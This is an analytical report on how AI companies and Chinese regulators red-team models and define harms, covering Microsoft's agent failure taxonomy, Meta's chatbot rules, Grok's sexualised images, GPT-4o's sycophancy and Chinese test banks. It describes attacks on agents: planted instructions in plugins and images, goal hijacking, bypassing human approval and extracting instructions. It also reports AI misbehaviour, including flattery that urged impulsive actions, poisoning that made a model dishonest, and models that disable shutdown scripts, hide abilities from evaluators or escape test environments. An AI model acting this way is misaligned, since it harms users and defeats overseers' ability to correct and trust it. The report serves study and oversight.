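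Recent work has concentrated on agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software. The team published a list of ways in which agents fail in April 2025, based largely on interviews and predictions. It revised the list in June 2026 after a year of attacking agents already in use. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories:

- Supply chain compromise: a tool or plugin from another company carries written instructions that change the agent's behaviour.
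- Goal hijacking: instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent towards something else.
- Trust escalation: one agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and another accepts the claim without checking.
- Visual attack: an image or web page looks harmless to a person but contains instructions for an agent that reads the screen.
- Session contamination: information planted early in a long task distorts later decisions.
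- Plugin abuse: an attacker exploits the standard methods for connecting agents to tools.
- Disclosure: the agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it must ask permission.

The red teamers most often succeeded by bypassing the steps where a person is supposed to approve an action. Many of their most damaging attacks began with getting the agent to disclose how it worked, often just by asking. Session contamination was hard to detect because no single step looked wrong. Finding it required analysis of the whole session, which most of the systems lacked.

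Grading one answer from one model can't reveal these failures. In most of them, the user is the victim, and the attacker may be a stranger who wrote a web page. Majumdar and colleagues criticised red teaming for concentrating on individual models, but Microsoft's work on agents is a substantial exception.

### Unlike tests and missing testers

The approach makes results hard to compare. If the team found four serious problems in a health assistant and nine in an image generator, the counts would not show which product is safer, because the testers looked for different harms by different methods. Even checking whether the health assistant had improved since the previous year would require repeating the same tests. Microsoft's post uses phrases such as "very high frequency" to describe how often its attacks on agents succeeded, but gives no counts, so readers could not use it to check whether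 next year's agents are better.

Microsoft's Bug Bar defines categories and severity levels for common security flaws and content problems. Staff can use it to compare two findings, but not to compare how thoroughly the team searched two products. Microsoft says its researchers found significant validity gaps in commonly used red-teaming metrics and in evaluations where one AI system grades another. Bullwinkel and colleagues leave several questions open, including how to standardise red teaming.

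The scope also depends on who is on the team. A group without a pharmacist may not think to ask about a dangerous combination of drugs, or may not recognise a wrong answer if it does. Automated graders do not fill this gap, because language models are less reliable at judging answers about medicine, cybersecurity or CBRN weapons than at identifying hate speech. Microsoft adds that most safety evaluations are in English and that testers need to redefine some harms for different political and cultural settings, not just translate the prompts.

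In July 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that no single internal team could fully reproduce the range of knowledge required. Its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents and a network of outside specialists who can join the company's operations. The laboratories choose their own research, so only the network directly adds people to test Microsoft's products. Microsoft already had outside help on some subjects. More than 250 clinicians helped evaluate Copilot Health, and eight firms and government institutes contributed expertise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

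### The Frontier Governance Framework

For its most advanced models, Microsoft also uses a fixed list. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same title as OpenAI's 2026 document, covers five capabilities in its February 2026 version:

1. CBRN weapons
2. Offensive cyber operations
3. Advanced autonomy, including the ability to carry out AI research
4. Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
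5. Harmful manipulation

The original version, from February 2025, had only the first three. Microsoft added the other two after the EU completed its code of practice and California and New York passed laws on frontier AI. The company has not yet set thresholds for either and is still researching how to evaluate them before release. Its transparency report says the 2026 changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy", so the longer list may not have led to any new tests.

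Microsoft rates the first three capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. A model rated high or critical needs further review and safeguards before release. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't bring the risk down to medium.

Microsoft first runs benchmarks of a model's general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, and assesses the model for the listed dangers only if it shows frontier capabilities. This filter is sensible for weapons, because a model that is bad at chemistry is unlikely to help much with a chemical weapon. For manipulation, it has the same weakness as Google DeepMind's use of general benchmarks to decide when to reassess a model. Microsoft plans to move towards testing for the dangers directly as evaluations improve.

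Under the cyber thresholds, a model that helps an unskilled attacker with simple phishing or social engineering is rated medium, and Microsoft may release it under its ordinary rules. The red team's scam caller would not reach the high level for cyberattack, which requires help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks, and there are no levels for manipulation. Microsoft therefore has to address scams through its broader programme, which includes product-based red teaming. It also relies partly on open-ended red teaming to find harms to add to the fixed list, but a harm qualifies only if it threatens national security or public safety on a large scale.

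## Meta, xAI and OpenAI: harms to individuals that came to light after release

Microsoft's red team starts from the product, so it can consider how a chatbot might hurt an individual user. Meta, xAI and OpenAI wrote frontier frameworks that start from mass death or economic ruin, and left smaller harms to other documents and teams. Between April 2025 and January 2026, after users or journalists objected, OpenAI had to withdraw a model, Meta a set of rules for its chatbots, and xAI part of an image editor. Only xAI's case was misuse in the strict sense, because the problem in the other two was how the chatbot itself treated people.

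### Meta's frontier framework

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. It covered six catastrophic outcomes in two domains, cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, according to the forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework*. These outcomes included the automated takeover of a corporate network that follows best security practice, and the automated discovery and use of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software.

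Meta works backwards from these outcomes. As the Future of Life Institute describes the 2025 version of Meta's framework, the company first defines an outcome, maps the causal pathways to it, and picks out threat scenarios that could be enough to bring it about. It then bases its tests on those scenarios.

The successor, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control as a third domain. To be included, an outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. These four criteria are close to OpenAI's five, without the one on measurement. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms will fail the test because they unfold gradually or can be partly repaired. It calls these harms serious and leaves them to "other safety and integrity processes" outside the framework.

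Meta still has very large-scale fraud on its list. The company imagines scam centres that use AI to choose victims, groom them and move the money, with one system running tens of thousands of realistic accounts. Experts identify the bottlenecks that now limit such operations, and Meta then tests whether a model would remove them. Meta promises thresholds for fraud but doesn't give any. It does give one for hacking, where a model needs no harder test if it scores below 75% on every category of simple challenges, with ten attempts at each.

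None of the outcomes on the list concerns what Meta's own chatbots say to users, which a different document covered.

### The rules for Meta's chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It covered Meta AI, the company's assistant, and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report, explains that the standards defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training these products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them.

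| Subject | Acceptable under the standards | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Children | "Romantic or sensual" conversation; remarks on a child's attractiveness | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Hate speech in general |
| False claims | An invented story about a living person's illness, labelled as untrue | The same story without the label |
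| Pictures of a celebrity | A harmless substitute for the picture requested | Nude or topless pictures |
| Violence | Adults, even elderly ones, being punched or kicked | Death or gore |

The standards set the limits of what a chatbot was allowed to do, as content rules normally do, and according to the document they did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable answers. Meta had evidently considered some of these limits carefully. For example, the suggested response to one request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift was a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

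Public sources don't show how Meta tested its chatbots against these rules before release, though two senators have asked. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every draft and version of the standards, together with the guidelines for evaluators, the refusal policies and any known gaps. Markey (2025), in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, asked whether Meta ever used the document in red teaming and whether its red teamers had access to it. The Reuters report doesn't answer Markey's questions, but that doesn't show that nobody tested the chatbots with accounts posing as children.

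Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters sent questions, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, which he said prohibit sexualised role play between adults and minors. He also admitted enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and declined to release the new version.

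At the end of August, Meta told TechCrunch that it would train its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or romance. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

### How a permissive rule hides a failure

Suppose a tester poses as a 14-year-old in 1,000 conversations with a chatbot, and the chatbot flirts in 200 of them. A grader then marks each transcript as a pass or a failure. If the grader's rulebook permits romantic conversation with a child, all 200 pass and the failure rate is zero. If the company deletes that rule and the grader marks the same transcripts again, the failure rate is 20%, even though the chatbot has not changed.

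More testing does not help with this, because ten thousand conversations would also produce zero failures, and the larger number would make the result look more trustworthy. Automated grading has the same weakness, since a company would normally base the grading model's instructions on the same rules. The error can also affect the product itself, because contractors who rate answers for training would have no reason to mark the flirtatious ones down, so the model would not learn to avoid them.

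The example shows what such a rule can lead to and does not describe what happened at Meta. If Stone is right that other policies prohibited these conversations, Meta's graders may have had two contradictory rules, and their results would have depended on which one they applied.

Meta had listed conversations with children in detail, so this case differs from those in which a risk drops out of red teaming because nobody lists it, measures it or considers it severe enough. A search of Meta's documents for missing harms would have found nothing wrong. Somebody had to read the rule and object to it, which is easier when the rule is public. Meta now promises to publish a "model spec" describing how its frontier models should behave, test how well they adhere to it, and report the results. Like any test of adherence, these tests won't show whether the rules themselves are right, but outsiders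 will at least be able to read the spec and object to it.

Red teamers who work without the company's definition of a failure provide another check. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role play with teenagers, which its reporters could recognise as a failure without Meta's definition.

### xAI's definition of catastrophe

xAI defined catastrophe by numbers from the start. In a draft of February 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that it would focus on requests posing a real risk of more than one hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. It called these "catastrophic malicious use events". The xAI (2025) framework of that August dealt with two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control.

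The next version, xAI (2025), is dated 30 December 2025, one day before requests for sexualised images surged on X, the social network xAI owns. The framework kept the two categories and adopted California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, which OpenAI's 2026 framework also follows.

The tests follow from the definition:

- For biology, xAI used questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, a set of flawed laboratory protocols in which the model has to find the mistake, and a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.
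- The same multiple-choice test has sections on chemistry and hacking, and a separate set of 40 professional-level challenges measures hacking skill.
- For loss of control, xAI measured dishonesty and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users.

Two of these areas had a pass mark for release. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on one benchmark. Neither the benchmarks nor the pass marks covered images.

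Under a general rule in the framework, xAI also trained its models to refuse requests that showed clear intent to commit crimes posing a risk of severe harm to others, but it used filters on requests and answers only for weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. The company's acceptable use policy separately prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children but, unlike the framework, set no pass mark.

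xAI counted public scrutiny of its chatbot, Grok, among its safeguards. The company argued that outsiders' reports are less useful for AI than for social media because most AI use is private. Grok, however, also answered people publicly on X, and xAI wrote that it monitored these exchanges, "observing and rapidly responding" to risks.

### What is known of testing before the image editor's launch

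xAI added image editing to X in December 2025. A user could reply to somebody's photograph, ask Grok to change it, and Grok would post the result in public.

The framework does not indicate how xAI tested this feature, and the company may have tested it under another process. heise online's *Media report* summarises a Washington Post investigation in which insiders said that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. According to the same insiders, the xAI team responsible for preventing serious harm to users had two or three members for most of 2025. OpenAI and other competitors had several dozen people in comparable roles.

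If the insiders' accounts to the newspaper are right, X's staff had identified the risk before launch and xAI lacked the people to examine it properly. The accounts do not show whether anyone ran a test or what a test found.

xAI also deliberately made sexual material part of its product. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* describes a waiver that xAI sent in spring 2025 to the staff who shaped Grok's answers, asking them to pledge to work with profane content, including sexual content. The Independent reports that Elon Musk, who runs the company, told engineers to emphasize sexual features that would keep users coming back. xAI's choice called for more testing than its competitors needed. Testing for any nudity works if a developer bans all sexual images, but a developer that permits some must also check that the person shown is real, adult and willing, and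 a model often can't determine this from the picture.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports to European regulators assessed Grok as a risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item", and the reports' discussion of protecting minors dealt mostly with checking users' ages. Vergnolle argues that the law required X to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The European Commission is still investigating.

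### Counting the images

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. Many users were asking it to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in sexual poses.

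Three groups estimated how much of this was sexual: the Times; the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online hate and disinformation; and AI Forensics, whose study Computer Weekly reported.

| Who counted | Images posted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Two AI models classified 525,000 images from the first week of January; reporters checked a selection | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
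| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted analysis of 20,000 images chosen at random | 65%, or about 3 million, were sexualised; more than 23,000 of these showed children |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Images from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok | 53% showed people in "minimal attire", most of them women |

The first two figures are compatible because the Times counted only women and chose a cautious estimate, while the Center also counted men and children and covered two more days. The larger figure is based on 12,995 sexualised images in the sample and an estimated total of 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

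The Center defined sexualised pictures broadly, counting any in which the person was in a sexual position, wore revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or was covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It classified pictures from their content alone, so it could not tell whether the person had agreed to the picture or was even real. Musk's own bikini picture, for example, would probably have counted. Three million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, and the number of people undressed against their will is unknown.

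The figure for children is based on 101 pictures in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about people's ages could add to the uncertainty. Even 19,000 in 11 days would be appalling. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which overstates the result, because 23,000 is a central estimate and the definition includes swimwear.

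For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Tools for making such material already existed, but X added a built-in audience, and the victim could find the result posted under her own photograph.

### The response to the Grok images

On 8 January, X first limited image creation to people who paid for certain features, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week, it announced that nobody could ask Grok's account on X for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. According to The Independent, xAI said it would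 block sexualised images of real people in countries where such images are illegal.

These measures reduced the harm but did not end it. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated material remained on Grok's platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites an undated Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users told it that the subjects had not consented.

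Regulators opened investigations faster than usual but have been slow to conclude them. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun inquiries by the third week of January, and French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, according to Branch's *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (2026). Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened its case on 12 January. One of its questions concerns testing in a broad sense: whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026).

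Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open on 14 October. By then, Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. It had set aside the duties specific to children after X fixed a fault in its age checks that was largely unrelated to Grok. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In September, Ofcom (2026) also warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December 2026.

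xAI's list of severe risks changed too, but in another direction. The xAI (2026) framework of 30 June has four domains: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The last is new, and xAI cites the EU's code of practice as the source of the term. Sexual images are not among the four, although xAI reserves the right to assess other risks.

A new clause that could matter more than the list allows xAI to run further evaluations when a model's "use or integrations into xAI's systems materially increase risk". Putting an image editor inside a social network is that kind of integration. But these evaluations are optional, and the clause belongs to a process for assessing systemic risks, so it would help only if xAI regarded sexualised images of individuals as a systemic risk.

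### OpenAI's flattering model

On 25 April 2025, ten days after it published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the chatbot praised almost anything they told it, and OpenAI began to roll the update back on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, the company wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people into impulsive actions.

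Sycophancy falls outside a framework that covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths. Unlike Meta, OpenAI had the right written rule, since its public Model Spec tells its models not to be sycophantic, but it had no test to check whether the model followed that rule.

OpenAI tested the update with its usual automated evaluations, safety checks, hands-on trials by experienced staff and an A/B test, which compared a small group of users' reactions to two versions. The automated results looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some of the staff felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and nobody had asked the staff to look for it. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the automated and A/B results despite the staff's concerns, and later called that the wrong decision.

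The update added a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which OpenAI believes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. This made the A/B test misleading, because it measured whether users were pleased, and the model had in part learned to please them. Such a test tends to produce favorable results even when the training has made the model more flattering.

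OpenAI promised to build evaluations for sycophancy into its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new models early. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality flaws, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the metrics looked good.

The episode influenced at least one competitor, xAI, whose framework of December 2025 includes a test for sycophancy and cites OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. xAI places the test under loss of control, treating sycophancy as a trait that might make a future system more dangerous. A test designed for that concern will not necessarily detect sycophancy that harms people now, such as a chatbot encouraging someone to stop taking their medication.

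### Emotional reliance and mental health emergencies

OpenAI wrote in May that it had not fully recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. That August, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him.

In October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimated how common such conversations were. In a given week, by its estimate, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company reported about 800 million weekly users that month, so these percentages correspond to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups.

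OpenAI warned that these conversations are hard to detect and that the estimates could change considerably as its methods improved. The estimates also do not measure harm caused by ChatGPT, because many people in distress would have been in distress anyway, and some may have got useful help.

The company already tested new models for their answers about suicide and self-harm. It now added two subjects to its standard tests before release, emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. To define a good answer it drew on more than 170 clinicians, and it reported the following results on deliberately difficult conversations:

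| Subject | GPT-5 as released in August 2025 | GPT-5 after the October update |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

The figures are the share of answers that met OpenAI's own standard. The first row shows that a model OpenAI released in August gave acceptable answers in about a quarter of the hard conversations on psychosis and mania, which its standard tests did not yet cover. Because OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty, the model's failure rate in ordinary use would have been much lower.

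Clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. That is respectable for a question on which professionals differ, but it makes the standard somewhat loose, so a gap of a few points between two models means little.

Later results have been uneven. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported a mental health score of about 0.92 out of 1 for the reasoning version, compared with 0.68 for the reasoning version of GPT-5.1, released a month earlier. OpenAI had therefore released GPT-5.1 with a mediocre score after it had added mental health to its standard tests. The October post did not set a minimum score for release. OpenAI now measures the harm before release, which is an improvement, but it had not tied the measurement to a decision as it does for biological weapons.

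### Usage policies and monitoring as the alternative

Meta's framework defends leaving such harms out on the usual ground that other processes already deal with them. There are good arguments for this. Halting a model's development because it flatters people would be odd when the company can simply restore the previous version. Harms to individuals are also much more varied than routes to a biological weapon, and a policy team that sees thousands of real cases should be better at writing rules for them than a committee on catastrophic risk.

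OpenAI's rollback supports this. No pre-release test caught the problem, but the company noticed it within days and reversed the update. The harm lasted less than a week for most users, and the rollback fully repaired the software. It helped that the change was sudden and easy to mock. If the model had become slightly more flattering every month, users would have had less to compare it with, and their thumbs-up ratings would have made the change look like an improvement.

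The Grok images are much harder to reconcile with the defence. xAI had the policy and unusually good conditions for monitoring, since Grok posted the pictures publicly on a network owned by the same company. X still didn't impose its first limit until eight days after Musk's post. The defence also depends on a company being able to repair harm it detects late. X could delete a picture from its own service, but not from the phones of people who had saved it.

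The Grok images meet at least two of Meta's four criteria. The pathway to harm was plausible, since X's own staff had reportedly described it. The victim feels the harm at once, and nobody can fully reverse it. Whether the harm was net new is debatable, because the tools existed elsewhere but not at that scale or with so little effort. The images fall short mainly on the remaining criterion, because three million humiliations are not a catastrophe under these frameworks' definition. That definition may be sensible for deciding when to stop developing a model, but it is a poor reason to rely on monitoring, which works best for harms that are slow or reversible.

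Meta's case shows a different weakness. Meta had a process outside its frontier framework, with 200 pages of rules and approval from the legal department and the chief ethicist, but that process approved the harmful rule. Moving the subject into the frontier framework would not have helped if the same people had written the same rule there. Monitoring for violations would not have helped either, because these conversations did not violate the standards. A leak led to the correction. Hawley wanted to know, among other things, how long the rules had been in effect.

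Defenders are probably right that these harms do not belong in the same category as biological weapons, but they are wrong to assume that the alternative is as binding. xAI would not release a model that answered one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but its framework set no equivalent limit for an image editor that undressed strangers. Testers could have checked such a limit with existing methods, by using photographs of consenting adults, asking Grok in a few hundred different ways to remove their clothes, and counting how often it complied.

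Testing the same feature for images of children is harder because making such an image is a crime in many countries, even by accident during a safety test. A red team therefore needs legal authorisation or an indirect method. For example, the team can check whether the model refuses the request before the editor runs, or whether it recognises that the person in an ordinary photograph is a child. Neither method fully replaces a test of the finished product, but both are possible before launch.

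## Chinese developers: a list of harms set by content regulation

Chinese companies take their main list of harms from the government. Unlike xAI's framework, that list has pass marks for what a chatbot says, especially about politics, but none for weapons or cyberattacks. These two harms appear mostly in official guidance and research institutes' work, which cannot keep a product off the market.

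### Thirty-one risks

China's July 2023 rules on generative AI are fairly abstract. The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard is aimed mainly at services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any popular chatbot. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft the standard, which also applies to their own services.

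An appendix lists 31 risks in five categories:

| Category | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, undermining national unity, promoting terrorism or pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region of origin, gender, occupation or health | 50 |
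| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's physical or mental health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, counselling or finance | 20 |

The first two categories take priority throughout the standard. Developers must also keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which only has to cover the 17 risks in those two categories. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a Bit Wise explainer based on the 2024 draft, calls political censorship "the bottom line for this standard".

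Much of the rest resembles an American usage policy, but none of the American frameworks has a counterpart to the entries on harming the national image or undermining national unity. The Chinese list does not name CBRN weapons or cyberattack. A recipe for a nerve agent might count as promoting terrorism or fall under a catch-all entry for other illegal content, but a developer could meet the minimum numbers of questions without writing any about nerve agents.

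The final list of risks seems to leave out some dangers deliberately. According to Bit Wise, a technical document from February 2024 told developers to pay attention to models that could write malware, help make biological or chemical weapons, or copy themselves. The draft standard that followed three months later did not contain this passage, and the final list does not include these dangers either.

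### Question banks and pass rates

Developers turn the list into three banks of questions, which they must update at least once a month.

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Coverage | Sample | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2,000 | All 31 risks | 1,000 answers checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of every listed risk, on both checks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | The 17 political and discrimination risks | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
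| Questions to answer | 500 | China's political system, history, culture and heroes; also gender, age, occupation and health | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The third test, on questions the model should answer, keeps developers from passing the second, on questions it should refuse, simply by making the model refuse too much. A chatbot that refused every question about Chinese history would do well on the second test but fail the third. The developer therefore has to train the model both to give acceptable answers and to recognize which questions to refuse.

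The 90% pass rate covers all the risks together, so risks with more questions affect the score more. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 20 on each of the seven violations of other people's rights, for a total of 140, or 7% of the bank. A model could defame someone or expose private information in every one of those answers and still score about 93% if it got everything else right. The eight political risks need at least 400 questions, or 20% of the same bank, so a model that failed all of those would fail the test.

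Allowing one bad answer in ten may be tolerable for content that does a little harm each time, but it would be far too lax for weapons, where a single useful answer can be enough to cause serious harm.

The tests also involve little red teaming. Bit Wise points out that they use plain questions and do not require jailbreak attempts. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, then describes them when the user asks which "false narratives" foreign media spread. Bit Wise adds that such a simple jailbreak does not work on real Chinese chatbots, partly because services usually close a conversation after a refusal. The final standard tells developers to monitor for injection attacks, but it still measures pass rates with questions drawn from the banks.

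### How binding the standard is

The standard is formally only a recommendation, and developers run its tests themselves. However, China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) explains that a company must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it can legally launch the model. Bit Wise reports that the company submits its question banks and keyword list with the application, and that officials then test the model. NetEase, which sells compliance services, says provincial offices often expect more than the standard requires. It advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%.

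Chinese content regulation gives testing for everyday harms more force than most American usage policies do, because a company that scores 85% on the content test still has to satisfy a regulator.

China's 2026 rules on AI companions ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The ban addresses one of the harms that Meta's internal rules once permitted.

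### What the companies publish

Little of this testing is public. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to 31 of them, only nine of which had one by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found no safety disclosure for 813. The companies may have tested these models privately, and the filing rules suggest they tested many of them. The count also weights minor and flagship releases equally.

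The companies publish much more about quality. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model DeepSeek released this year, breaks down results by type of task. Of 96 search questions that called for an opinion or an evaluation, V4 beat its predecessor on 30, lost on 8 and tied on 58. Other tables compare V4's Chinese news reports, technical documents and creative writing with Gemini's.

Alibaba described its safety work in a white paper in February 2024. Bit Wise found that the paper's outline closely follows the regulator's requirements, from filtering training data to monitoring what users type. Alibaba attributed most of the risk, by which it meant forbidden content, to malicious users. A developer can follow this approach thoroughly without learning whether its model can hack a bank.

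Chinese institutes fill part of the gap. In July 2025 CAICT, a government-backed research academy, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It judged one a controllable risk, three low risk and nine medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous, so customers can't use them to choose a model.

### Yellow lines and red lines

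The closest Chinese equivalent to a frontier safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China. The framework analyses each threat according to where the model is in use, who or what would cause the harm, and which capability would make it possible.

The framework then sets a red line, which is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line, which is a concrete scenario that could contribute to it. For example, the red line might be an attack that cuts off a region's electricity, and the yellow line a model that can break into a realistic copy of a power company's network on its own. The yellow line serves as an early warning, similar to Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. A model below it is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with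 routine monitoring. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release. If it also crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) applied this scheme to 18 models from Chinese, American and European developers, none of which crossed a red line. A February 2026 paper of the same title, by Liu, Yu and colleagues, updated five of the seven risk areas.

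| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | Updated in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No model crossed the yellow line | Yes |
| Biological and chemical | Could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone | No |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Yes |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line | Yes |
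| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Collusion between agents, tested with fraud | No zone assigned | No |

The list is broader than OpenAI's because it includes both persuasion and fraud. The gap in biology and chemistry is harder to defend. In 2025 the laboratory wrote that it needed detailed threat models and deeper tests before it could say more about these risks, but the update included neither.

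The February update covered 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese. In the persuasion tests, language models tried to change the opinions of other language models, and recent reasoning models were much more successful than earlier generations. Liu and colleagues developed a training method that reduced the measured shift in opinion by up to 62.36%. The reduction is large, but unlike the results of Google DeepMind's experiments, it is weak evidence about people.

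In another experiment, contaminating 1% to 5% of the training data with flawed examples was enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. The experiment was about accidental harm, but the result also matters for misuse, because anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public.

Most of these models belong to other organisations. If the laboratory placed one of Alibaba's models in the red zone, it could recommend a suspension but not impose one.

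### Official guidance and company frameworks

Chinese government guidance is giving more attention to severe risks. On 14 September 2026, TC260, the committee responsible for the content standard, published the third version of a general AI safety framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, says the committee worked under the internet regulator's guidance. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version had already given more attention to catastrophic risks and open-source models.

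TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls for research into common principles for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI. It warns that people can now launch complex cyberattacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that attackers could build and spread autonomous weapons for such attacks. It also describes models that disable shutdown scripts, hide their abilities from evaluators, or break out of a test environment into real systems. Whereas OpenAI starts from a number of deaths, TC260 proposes grading risks by the system's setting, its capability and how widely people use it.

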